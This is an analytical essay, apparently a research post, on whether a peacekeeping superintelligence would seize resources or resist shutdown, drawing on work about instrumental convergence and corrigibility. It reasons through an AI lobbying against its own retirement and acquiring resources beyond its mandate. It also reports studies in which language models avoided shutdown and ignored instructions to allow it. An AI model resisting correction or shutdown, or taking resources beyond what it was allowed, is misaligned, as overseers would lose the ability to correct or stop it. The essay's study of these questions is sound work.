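The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) put the world's military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, which was 2.5% of world output, or $352 per person. The United States accounted for 33% of the total and China for 12%. The 32 members of NATO spent $1,581 billion, or 55% of the total.

NATO is a fair stand-in for the strongest coalition today. To outspend it by 1.5 to 1, an enforcer would need about $2,370 billion a year, just over 2% of world output. This would come on top of the 2.5% that countries already spend on defence, for as long as they kept their own forces. The comparison is crude, because a year's spending doesn't measure the weapons a coalition already has, and a superintelligence would presumably get much more out of each dollar than a defence ministry does.

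Peacetime spending also understates what a coalition could spend in a conflict. Ukraine spent an estimated 40% of its output on its armed forces in 2025, and Russia 7.5%. If communities with half the world's output armed themselves at Ukraine's rate, they would spend 20% of world output, and an enforcer that had to outspend them by 1.5 to 1 would need 30%. Nobody would willingly set aside that much in advance, so an enforcer that depended on force alone would have to expand during the crisis, when the communities were most afraid of it.

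Bostrom's figure for surveillance is lower, but it dates from 2019 and assumes a hypothetical price. He calculated that if the cost of monitoring one person fell to about $140 a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output. At the population and output implied by SIPRI's figures, the total would be about $1,150 billion a year, or roughly 1%. He chose the price to show when such a system would become affordable, so it is a poor guide to what one would cost now. It also covers only watching people, and an enforcer would have to watch factories, data centres and rocket launches as well.

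If the enforcer could do its job with universal surveillance and a small force, it might cost less than the armies it replaced. Bostrom thought that at $140 a person, the system would probably pay for itself through savings on police, courts and prisons alone. He also estimated that humanity had spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, so deterrence without an enforcer has been expensive too. But the communities would have to pay for both the enforcer and their own armies until they trusted it enough to disband them.

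### Growth

An enforcer's needs grow with the communities' capacity. If every community doubles its capacity, their total rises to 200 units, the strongest coalition has 80, and the enforcer needs 120, which is 60 more than before. Its share of all capacity, including its own, is still 37.5%. Its needs also grow if it relies on surveillance. Factories that are twice as productive can make 4 units of weapons in two weeks instead of 2, so the enforcer needs 6 units of force unless it also learns to detect the production in half the time.

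Military spending has followed much the same pattern. SIPRI found that it rose 41% in real terms between 2016 and 2025, while its share of world output rose only from 2.2% to 2.5%. Countries that feel threatened by one another mostly spend in proportion to the size of their economies.

Uneven growth can raise the share of capacity the enforcer needs. If only the coalition's members double their capacity, the communities' total rises to 140 units, of which the coalition has 80. The enforcer again needs 120, but this is now 46% of all capacity, including its own. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes more than 20 years to double, which leaves time to negotiate over the enforcer's share. If advanced AI made capacity double every year, the enforcer would need about a thousand times as much after ten years, and an agreement that fixed its capacity at a set number of units would be out of date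 almost immediately. Limiting the communities' growth would hold the need down, but they would lose the benefits of that growth.

### When defence is easier than attack

The margin of 1.5 to 1 is itself a guess, and the right figure depends on whether force is more effective in attack or in defence. If one unit of defence can hold off two units of attack, the enforcer would need only 20 units to protect a victim against the coalition's 40, before any safety margin, and fewer if the victim had forces of its own.

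But an enforcer sometimes has to attack. If the coalition is building a forbidden AI behind its own defences, the enforcer would need 80 units to overcome the same 40 and get in. Strong defences therefore reduce the resources needed to keep communities from invading one another, but increase those needed to enforce rules about what happens inside them. Both proposals require the enforcer to do both jobs, so it would need enough resources to attack, unless the communities let its sensors and forces in before any dispute arose.

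In Wiblin's account, the safest arrangement for a civilisation is to take stars apart for their hydrogen and live in billions of habitats that move about at random. Attacking it would be, in Millidge's phrase, "like trying to punch holes in a fog," and inspecting it would be hard for the same reason. A single enforcer near the central star could no longer see everything, and it might need a presence in every habitat large enough to be dangerous.

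Earth has none of these defences. Everyone lives on one planet, and anyone with a telescope could predict its position far into the future. An enforcer here can't assume that defence will be easier than attack. Where attack is easier, the enforcer has to stop weapons from being used at all, and a larger force doesn't help much if two units of weapons are already enough to destroy a city. Force is useless once somebody has triggered vacuum decay, so the enforcer would have to rely almost entirely on watching.

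### What nobody can estimate yet

Some of these quantities can be roughly estimated. Military budgets and camera prices are public, and diplomats can make reasonable guesses about which countries would take the same side. The minimum size of a dangerous workshop is much harder to estimate. Forethought expects it to depend on what mature technology allows, including the least equipment needed to build a probe and launch it at close to the speed of light.

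Nobody knows how much computing power an enforcer would need to stay ahead of other AIs. It might need only a tenth of its rivals' computing power if its designers had found better methods than anyone else, but more than all its rivals combined if those methods were common knowledge. It is equally uncertain whether weapons that haven't been invented yet would favour attack or defence.

How quickly factories could switch to making weapons may matter most. In the table, the coalition produces one unit of weapons a week. If automated factories could produce one a day, an enforcer that took the same two weeks to stop them would face 14 units instead of 2. It would then need 21 units of force, seven times as much, even though the communities' capacity had not grown.

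## Would it stop once it had enough?

Even an enforcer with large needs might be tolerable if it stopped once they were met. But a maximising enforcer would have a reason to continue, because one more sensor or power station could always make a breach slightly less likely. Agents don't act on every reason they have, though, and Thorstad bases his criticism of the instrumental convergence thesis on this point.

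He separated three claims that people tend to run together. Applied to resources, they are:

- **Goal Realization:** resources would help agents with a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue resources.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue resources so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

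Establishing Goal Realization requires knowing only what the goals are and what resources can do. Goal Pursuit is harder to establish because it also depends on everything else the agents care about. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is harder still to establish, because it depends on how far the agents would go. Thorstad does pursue money, in that he hopes to receive his salary every month, but few people would do serious harm to get money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most people find the idea unappealing.

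Goal Realization is easy to accept for an enforcer, since sensors and computing power help it prevent breaches. Whether it would seek more of them than its mandate provides depends on whether it cares about anything besides breaches, such as what the communities lose or the limits in the mandate. Whether it would cause a catastrophe to get them depends on how much it cares about those things compared with peace.

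Thorstad described two ways an agent could get this comparison badly wrong. In "catastrophic underweighting", it gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", it values its goal so highly that an achievable level of success outweighs that harm. He doubted that training would produce errors this large. But swamping is a greater danger for an enforcer than for most systems, because its designers want it to value peace highly. The earlier example, in which the enforcer would ruin one of 1,000 communities to make them all slightly safer, was swamping on a small scale.

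Part of Thorstad's case is that language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against the fear that an AI would take a badly worded goal literally, but weaker evidence about what a system would do with real power. An enforcer could also go too far without misunderstanding anyone, if its founders really meant that peace comes first.

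### Goals picked at random

Thorstad concluded that showing that an agent will seek power in a troubling way requires substantial assumptions about its motives. He drew partly on *Instrumental Divergence*, a philosophy paper in which Gallow worked out what a rational agent would probably do if its desires were random.

Gallow also thought that a thing's usefulness is weak evidence that an agent will pursue it. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many projects, but earning it would take more time than the money is worth to him. An agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it stopped to gather resources or improve its own mind.

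In Gallow's model, every way the world could turn out gets a random score for how much the agent likes it. The scores are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to fall above that average as below it by the same amount. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected score. Given any two acts, it is therefore equally likely to prefer either, even if one gains resources and the other gives them up.

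Gallow found three biases when there are more than two acts or more than one stage. If the scores follow a bell curve, the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act that is certain to lead to one world gets that world's score, which may be very high, while an act equally likely to lead to any of 100 worlds gets the average of their scores, which is nearly always middling and so rarely the highest.

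The agent also tends to prefer acts that leave it more choices later. Suppose it is offered 100 prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. It will almost certainly turn down the first, which has only a 1% chance of being its favourite. In many situations the agent is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them, because with different desires it would later make choices that it now likes less.

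Gallow found no general bias towards resources or survival. The preference for options that leave more choices later can even work against survival. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again if it survives. Other things being equal, an agent that settles on a complete plan at the start is much more likely to play, because many more of its possible plans begin with playing.

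These results don't rule out some instrumental convergence. The even odds apply to a choice between two complete plans, and most of the best plans might still begin with the same step. If acquiring resources early made thousands of further plans possible, most random agents might start by doing so, just as most turn down the first prize. But plans that depend on new technology tend to leave more to chance, so random agents are less likely to choose them. Gallow's theorems don't establish which effect would be larger.

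Gallow accepted random desires only for the sake of argument, and an enforcer's desires would be far from random. Its founders would choose a goal that gives nearly the same high score to a vast number of peaceful worlds and a much lower score to every world with a breach. Even if training went somewhat wrong, the resulting goal would probably be closer to the intended one than a random goal. So Gallow's even odds don't show that an enforcer would leave resources alone, and a proof that most random agents want resources wouldn't show that an enforcer would take them.

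### An agent that is easy to please

Tarsney also began with random goals. He proved that no complete ranking of situations by how much power they give can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose, because agents with different goals want different kinds of power.

His proof compares two situations. In one, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the rest are equally likely. In the other, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes, ruling one out leaves the other nine with a 1/9 chance each. Promoting one gives it a 1/4 chance and each of the others a 1/12 chance. The table shows the expected value for two agents.

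| What the agent values | If it can rule out one outcome | If it can promote one outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Tarsney called agents like the one in the top row "easy to please", meaning that they find most outcomes close to ideal and particularly want protection against the few worst. This remark was an explanation of the proof, not a theorem, but it describes an enforcer well, since an enforcer doesn't mind how a community lives as long as nobody invades it.

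An easily pleased enforcer would have no reason to run the communities' schools or decide what they worship unless these things affected the chance of a breach. But it would want control over weapons, laboratories and large computers, which are among the things communities most want to control themselves. Being easily pleased also wouldn't limit how much protection it would want.

Tarsney's other result is that no expected-utility maximiser, whatever its goal, could do better than to have absolute power, which he defined as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good. He therefore thought that instrumental convergence would predict most about agents with a good chance of gaining such power. It might predict little in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

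The thesis predicts most about agents that are much more powerful than any rival, and the proposals put the enforcer in that position. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* predicts that it will be "by far the most capable AI", and Forethought's enforcer has a decisive strategic advantage in its own star system.

But Tarsney made exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good without more power, and for cases where seeking it has serious downsides. An enforcer could fall under the first exception. If it already has a 99.99% chance of keeping the peace, even absolute power could raise that by at most 0.01 percentage points. It could seize resources easily, but whether it would depends on whether it judges the downside of seizing them to be even smaller than this gain.

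### Where it would stop

Suppose that an enforcer with no extra resources faces a 1% chance of a breach, and that every 10 units it acquires cut this chance in half. After *x* units the chance is

0.01 ÷ 2^(*x*/10).

The first unit lowers the chance of a breach by about 1 in 1,500, and each later unit lowers it by a little less. The enforcer also counts taking a unit as a harm, measured as a fraction of the harm a breach would do. It takes another unit as long as doing so lowers the chance of a breach by more than this fraction. If the fraction is one millionth, the enforcer stops after the 94th unit.

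The last column of the table covers a less favourable case, in which each halving takes twice as many units as the one before: 10 for the first, 20 for the second, 40 for the third and so on.

| Cost of each unit, as a fraction of the harm of a breach | Units taken if every 10 units halve the risk | Chance of a breach that remains | Units taken if each halving takes twice as many units as the last |
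| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hundred-thousandth | 61 | 1 in 6,900 | 90 |
| One millionth | 94 | 1 in 68,000 | 306 |
| One billionth | 194 | 1 in 69 million | 9,990 |
| Zero | No limit | Always falling | No limit |

An enforcer will eventually stop taking resources only if it gives some weight to how much it takes. When every 10 units halve the risk, even a tiny weight is enough to limit its use substantially. If the designers set that weight a thousand times too low, at a billionth instead of a millionth, the enforcer takes about twice as much. In the less favourable case, where extra resources stay useful for longer, the same mistake makes it take more than 30 times as much. The harm from a mistake therefore depends on how quickly extra resources stop being useful, and nobody knows this for a real enforcer.

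The stopping point also depends on the communities' technology. If that technology improved so much that a halving took 20 units instead of 10, an enforcer that counts each unit it uses as a loss of a millionth would stop at 169 units instead of 94.

### Settling for a level of risk

Designers could also tell the enforcer how much safety is enough. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" for this kind of choice. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes it as behaviour organised around an aspiration level instead of an optimum. A person selling a house might satisfice by accepting the first offer above a certain price. If the enforcer's aspiration level were a breach risk of at most 1 in 10,000, it could stop after 67 units in the example where every 10 units halve the risk.

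*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) offers a way to specify such goals. The designers set a minimum probability for each event that people want and a maximum probability for each event that they want to avoid. An algorithm then aims for results within those limits. The designers could also limit the enforcer's own conduct, for example by allowing at most a one-in-a-million chance that it exceeds its provision. But the enforcer might not be able to meet this limit and the others at once, so the designers would have to decide which takes priority.

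A bound on the risk of a breach doesn't by itself keep the enforcer's needs small, because a plan that takes 67 units and one that takes 1,000 both satisfy it. *Non-maximizing policies* reports that its algorithm avoids maximising in more situations than an ordinary satisficer does. That helps, but an agent can take far too much without maximising anything.

Satisficing also protects the communities least in a crisis. If a new weapon pushed the risk above the bound, an enforcer with no other limits would accept any loss to the communities if that brought the risk back down. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* notes that an organism's attitude to risk can switch depending on whether it has met its goal. A similar switch could make an enforcer suddenly willing to gamble.

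The aspiration level might also change after the designers set it. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) explains that, in Simon's theory, people raise their aspirations when they easily find satisfactory options and lower them when they don't. This makes sense for a manager looking for a supplier, but an enforcer that worked this way would demand more safety as it became more powerful, because safety would become easier to get. Designers could forbid it to change the level, but they would then have to choose a level that suits conditions they can't foresee.

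That choice gets harder the longer the peace has to last. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a breach each year adds up to nearly 10% over 1,000 years and 63% over 10,000. For Forethought's 10¹⁵ star systems, even a lifetime risk of 1 in 10¹⁵ per system would be too high, and reaching that level would take 432 units in the halving example. If people want peace to last for a very long time, "enough" may not be much less than a maximiser would take.

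A system could also satisfy the wording of its goal without doing its job. An enforcer required to keep its own risk estimate below 1 in 10,000 could do so by ignoring sensors that detected danger. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied a similar problem in small AI agents that learn by trial and error. The agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a simple grid. They also had three artificial needs that grew over time, and earned a reward for relieving them. This reward had a ceiling, and on every layout Metoyer checked, some route to the goal would have earned more than that.

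Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset their needs directly. They learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action but in only 2 of 80 with it, although the best strategy would have been to use the reset once or twice and still go to the goal. The ceiling on the reward didn't prevent this. When Metoyer added a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, the agents learned the task in every run, but with a penalty of only 0.01, they learned it in 3 of 20. These agents were very simple, and they failed because they learned badly, which a superintelligence presumably wouldn't do. The experiments are better evidence that a ceiling can fail than that a penalty would work for an enforcer.

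### Charging it for what it takes

A penalty for each unit used makes the enforcer weigh that unit against the safety it brings, so it has a reason to prefer 67 units to 1,000. The designers could set a higher penalty for taking energy that a community uses for heating than for taking sunlight that falls on an empty desert. They would also have to penalize lost privacy, fear and every other harm that matters to the communities. If they left one out, the enforcer would cause any amount of that harm whenever doing so made a breach less likely.

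*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) suggests that this problem gets worse as an agent becomes more capable. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect substitute for what people want causes a catastrophe unless the substitute contains an astronomical amount of information about what they want. Suitable limits on the agent's capabilities can prevent this while still letting it improve on the present state of affairs. But an enforcer has to be more capable than any AI that might challenge it, so its designers could limit it only so far. They could perhaps keep its abilities narrow, for example by making it very good at finding weapons and poor at persuading people.

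A penalty on resource use also lets the enforcer take as much as it considers worth the penalty. If a breach becomes ten times as likely, the enforcer in the halving example takes 128 units instead of 94. This may be the right response to a greater danger, but the communities couldn't know in advance how much they would have to give up. They would also have to trust the enforcer's estimate of the danger.

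### Limits it would never trade away

Nozick, whose minimal state inspired these proposals, thought that rights should work not like prices but as "side constraints", meaning limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal. Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* illustrates this with a sheriff who can execute one innocent person to prevent a riot that would kill ten other innocent people. If the sheriff's goal is to minimize rights violations, the execution looks like the right choice. Under a side constraint, however, the sheriff may not kill the innocent person, even to prevent ten other killings.

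The same difference could determine what an enforcer does. Suppose it expects five invasions and could prevent them all by illegally seizing one community's reactors. If it wants the fewest breaches, it seizes the reactors even if it counts the seizure as a breach, because the result is one breach instead of five. An enforcer with a side constraint would look for another way to stop the invasions, and if it found none, it would let them happen.

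The constraint also has to apply to each act individually. An enforcer that tried to minimize its total violations over its existence might seize one reactor today to avoid having to seize three next year.

Tarsney allowed for something similar in agents averse to seeking power. If there is no limit to how strong the aversion can be, we can't be sure that such an agent will take power even when power would help it. He thought that when we know nothing about an agent, we have no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. But the enforcer's designers could try to build the aversion in.

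Side constraints are hard to apply to acts that only might violate someone's rights. Reason's *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, a review of Nozick's book, notes that he gave a central chapter to such acts but developed only part of a theory about them. Much of what an enforcer does would carry this kind of risk. If it shoots down a missile, the debris might kill someone in a neutral town. An enforcer forbidden to take any such risk could hardly act at all, but one allowed a one-in-a-million risk each time would probably have killed somebody after a million interceptions. Its designers could limit the total risk instead, but it would then have to decide which interceptions justified using some of that allowance, so it would again be weighing possible rights violations against benefits.

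It is also hard to say how strict the constraints should be. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that Nozick slid from claiming that something holds "to some extent" to claiming that it holds "entirely". People can agree that the sheriff shouldn't kill one person to save ten and still disagree about killing one to save a million. In a footnote, Nozick left open whether one may violate rights to avert a "catastrophic moral horror".

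An enforcer exists to prevent catastrophes such as vacuum decay. If its constraints had no exceptions, it would let someone trigger vacuum decay if stopping them required taking any energy without permission. If the constraints had an exception for catastrophes, the enforcer could invoke it whenever its main job became difficult. The founders could keep the power to grant exceptions, but this would work only if they had enough time to decide.

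A strict limit on resources would at least be predictable. If the founders capped the enforcer in the halving example at 50 units, it would leave a 1-in-3,200 chance of a breach. If the danger turned out to be ten times greater than they had thought, the chance would be 1 in 320, and the enforcer would have to ask the communities for more.

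## Would it have to secure its own continuity?

A cap on resources protects the communities only if the enforcer respects it. If the enforcer doesn't, their last safeguard is to switch it off. Whether it would let them depends partly on what has to survive for the peace to last.

Continuity can mean the survival of the system, the office or the rules. The system is one particular AI, with its memories and the machines it runs on. The office is the position of enforcing the rules, whichever system holds it. A town can replace its police chief without losing its police force or its laws. Similarly, peace between communities needs rules that everyone knows and an office that is never empty, but the first system doesn't have to hold that office forever.

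An enforcer that wants as few breaches as possible should therefore step aside for a successor that would do the job better. It would have a reason to resist a successor it considered worse, or retirement without a successor. It would also want to avoid a gap in the handover. In the earlier example of a coalition that arms in secret, a ten-week gap would leave the new enforcer needing 15 units of force on its first day instead of 3. The founders could avoid this by running both systems until the new one had taken over.

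Whether an enforcer would have to secure its own continuity depends partly on how its goal is worded. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that if a goal requires an agent to keep operating for some time, an early shutdown means the agent achieves less of it. This follows from the goal and requires no general theory of what agents want. An enforcer with the goal "I keep the peace" would always achieve less of it by retiring, while one with the goal "somebody keeps the peace" would achieve less only if nobody else could do the job as well.

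### Why the office can't have a closing date

Deterrence depends on what people expect to happen later. Suppose everyone knows that the enforcer will shut down in year 50 with no replacement, and that a community needs five years to arm. From year 45 onwards, every community has a reason to arm, because those that are ready in year 50 can attack those that aren't. This applies even to peaceful communities, since they can't be sure that their neighbours are peaceful.

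The enforcer is still at full strength in year 45 and can stop open rearmament. But it may have to stop everyone at once, and some preparations are hard to forbid. A community can train engineers, or build factories that could quickly switch to making weapons. If these preparations take another five years, communities have a reason to begin them in year 40.

Punishments also deter less as the enforcer nears its end. Suppose it punishes an attack by cutting off the attacker's trade for ten years, so that the attacker loses 1 unit a year. In year 20, this loss outweighs any gain of less than 10 units. In year 48, the enforcer has only two years left, so the loss outweighs only gains of less than 2 units. An enforcer that physically stops attacks has less of this problem than one that relies on penalties.

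Leaving the date to chance would spread the danger over time. If the enforcer had a 2% chance of ending each year, it would also last 50 years on average, but the chance of its ending within the next five years would always be just under 10%. Communities would then always have a weak reason to arm, instead of an overwhelming one near the end.

Forethought suggests a closing date when the galaxies have drifted out of one another's reach. No galaxy would then have a reason to arm against another, because its army could never get there. Forethought adds that the vast majority of lives might come after that date, in which case only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But gravity holds the stars of a galaxy together, so neighbouring star systems could still attack each other. The year-50 problem would return inside every galaxy with more than one community, unless something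 else kept the peace there.

The enforcer must therefore keep the office filled for as long as the communities can reach one another. The usual arguments that an AI would protect itself go further, because they concern the survival of the particular system that holds the office.

### Counting the goals that favour survival

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that self-protection is normal for agents with almost any goal. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves from state to state and each state gives it a reward. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. They kept the layout of states fixed and asked which behaviour would be best under different reward functions, which specify how much reward each state gives.

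For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or carry on and settle permanently in state A, B or C, and it maximizes its long-run average reward. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to shutdown and the other three states in 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of them, so the agent shuts down in those six cases and carries on in the other 18. If it could settle in 99 states instead of three, it would shut down in only 1% of cases.

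The theorem works by swapping rewards in the same way. Suppose one action leads to a large set of long-run outcomes, another leads to a smaller set, and the large set contains a copy of the smaller one. Whenever a reward function favours the smaller set, swapping the rewards between matching outcomes gives a reward function that favours the larger set. So among all the rearrangements of any list of rewards, at least as many favour the larger set as the smaller. Shutdown is a single outcome, while carrying on usually leads to many. In the video game Pac-Man, the player can reach thousands of outcomes by avoiding the ghosts and only one by running into them. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even if they have nothing to do with the game's normal score.

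Turner and colleagues also defined the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onward, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate γ is the weight of a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two random numbers averages 2/3. With 99 places, each one step away, the power is 0.99.

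The theorem covers only perfectly optimal agents in finite worlds that they can fully observe, although Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to hold more widely. They also acknowledged that designers try to choose good rewards rather than pick them at random. They conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

Thorstad objected to the counting itself. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of everything the agent could do outside, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Anyone who accepts this conclusion has to admit that designers can easily fix the danger by offering their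 agents a Dreamland. The alternative is that a sensible agent would recognise the trick and value all the Dreamland states about equally. Thorstad sympathised with this answer, and it is surely the better one. But if many ways of counting sheep are worth no more than one, we can't predict much about where an agent will go from the number of states it can reach.

He also argued that we learn little about what an agent will do by rearranging its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime. But the number of such rearrangements doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime, because he learned his values rather than getting them at random. He thought a superintelligence with reasonable training could similarly learn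 that shutting itself down is better than harming humanity.

His remaining objection was that the theorem concerns the wrong step of the argument for an AI catastrophe, because an agent that resists shutdown may not want to take power from anyone. This objection matters less for an enforcer, since even a harmless wish to stay in office would be a problem if the communities wanted it to leave.

Thorstad's objections seem strong enough that Turner's theorem adds little to the case against an enforcer. The problem remains, though, because the enforcer's goal isn't random. The enforcer cares what happens in the world after it shuts down. Little is lost if a good successor keeps the peace, but if nobody takes over, the shutdown may cause the breaches that the enforcer exists to prevent, so it has a reason to resist.

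### Would it have to keep its goals?

The communities may want to change the rules but keep the system. Bostrom expected agents to resist changes to their final goals, because an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about. Gallow found some support for this even for agents with random desires.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argued in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguished means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argued that an agent that gives up a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because any failure to achieve the goal comes later, when the agent no longer has that goal.

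In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic replied with a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. According to the paper, it isn't irrational for her not to press it. The critic thought she is irrational at the moment she decides not to, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows she won't get one without pressing the button.

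The critic seems to be right about any agent that judges the future by what it wants now. Southan replied in the discussion that the claim is narrower than it sounds. He accepted that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. He denied only that instrumental rationality forbids giving the goal up, and he made no prediction about what an AI would do.

How an enforcer evaluates the future matters more. Another participant compared two kinds of agent. The first scores every future moment by its present values, so it tries to protect those values. An enforcer of this kind might resist a lawful amendment that allowed a weapon it now forbids. The second scores each moment by the values it will have at that moment, so it would want to give itself very easy goals at once. An enforcer of this kind could score perfectly on keeping the peace by no longer counting invasions as breaches.

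The founders want an enforcer that changes its rules when it receives a valid amendment and at no other time. They could try to give it the final goal of carrying out whatever the mandate currently says. An amendment would then change its duties but not its goal, so it would have no reason to protect the old rules. But it might have a reason to campaign for a mandate that was easier to carry out.

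### Accepting correction

Researchers call an agent "corrigible" if it accepts correction and shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the definition that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. Under that definition, a corrigible agent tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

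An AI that always did what people wanted would shut down whenever they wanted it to. But as *The Shutdown Problem* explains, builders may fail to create one and would find it hard to tell whether they had succeeded. A shutdown button that always works would protect people either way.

But an agent can influence whether anyone presses the button. Thorstad summarises a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can make a press more likely, make it less likely or leave the button alone. Under fairly standard assumptions about rational preferences, the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers to keep running, and to cause it if it prefers to shut down. The most important assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering, not about the interference itself.

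An enforcer's shutdown button might be a vote among the major powers. Suppose the vote has a 10% chance of retiring the enforcer. The enforcer could lobby to lower this chance to 2% or raise it to 30%. If it stays, it expects a 99% chance of keeping the peace. The table shows the overall chance of peace for each of two possible successors.

| What the enforcer does | Chance that it retires | Chance of peace if the successor would achieve 95% | Chance of peace if the successor would achieve 99.5% |
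| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lobbies to stay | 2% | 98.92% | 99.01% |
| Leaves the vote alone | 10% | 98.60% | 99.05% |
| Lobbies to go | 30% | 97.80% | 99.15% |

Leaving the vote alone is never the best choice in the table, and it would become so only if the enforcer counted interference as a harm in itself. With the weaker successor, lobbying to stay gains 0.32 percentage points, so that harm would have to count for at least as much.

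Requiring a consensus to retire the enforcer makes it easier for the enforcer to interfere. If six powers must agree, and each has an independent 90% chance of voting for retirement, the chance of a consensus is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If the enforcer uses persuasion to halve one power's chance of voting for retirement, the chance of a consensus falls to 27%. The enforcer could also try to influence which states count as major powers.

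Thorstad thought that Thornley's theorem leaves out the effect of a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it on the ground, but drops it when he asks. An artificial agent could likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when people ask it to. An urgent request to stop also gives the agent reason to take more seriously the possibility that it is about to cause a disaster. And an agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying a request and obstructing it.

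This is a good reply for an AI whose users would want it gone only if something were wrong. An enforcer is in a harder position, because a community planning an invasion would also want it gone. A request to shut down might mean that the enforcer is malfunctioning or that it is doing its job well. It can't defer to whoever asks, so it needs a reliable way to recognise a valid order, and it has to obey that order even when it thinks the voters are making a mistake.

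Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad discusses, tried to train indifference to shutdown directly by rewarding small agents for having no preference between longer and shorter lives. The agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button to make the game last longer. They learned to choose the length of the game almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. Thorstad objected that such an agent will give up any number of coins it could have collected in a longer game. An enforcer trained this way would have a worse problem, because if it didn't care how long it lasted, it wouldn't use any resources to defend itself against a coalition that wanted to destroy it, and deterrence would fail. It would need to be indifferent to lawful retirement but still resist an attack.

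*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) considers an agent that wants to be shut down. Soares and colleagues had worried that such an agent would manipulate people into switching it off, but the paper argues that this problem isn't so serious. It looks more serious for an enforcer, because the easiest way to get itself shut down might be to let a war start.

The founders could instead absolutely forbid the enforcer to influence the vote. But the voters need to know how dangerous retirement would be, and the enforcer may be the only one with the sensors to tell them. Even an honest report that the risk of war would rise to 5% would influence the vote, so the ban could keep voters from learning the risk. A workable rule would have to allow honest answers and forbid selective ones, and the voters would need an independent way to tell them apart.

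### What present AI systems do

Experiments on language models can test only a small part of this, because no model in them had an office to defend or the power to keep peace between states. *The Law of Stop* (2026) warns that the dilemmas in these studies are stylised, that the models often suspect a test, and that nobody has measured how often such behaviour occurs in the real world. A superintelligence would understand its situation and its instructions far better than these models did. That could make it more obedient or better at getting its way, and the experiments can't show which.

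In the study that Thorstad considers the most comprehensive, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and continued in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers added that this instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

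*The Law of Stop* reports that most models resisted more often when the researchers moved the shutdown instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions. It also reports that some models resisted up to 97% of the time even when explicitly told to allow shutdown.

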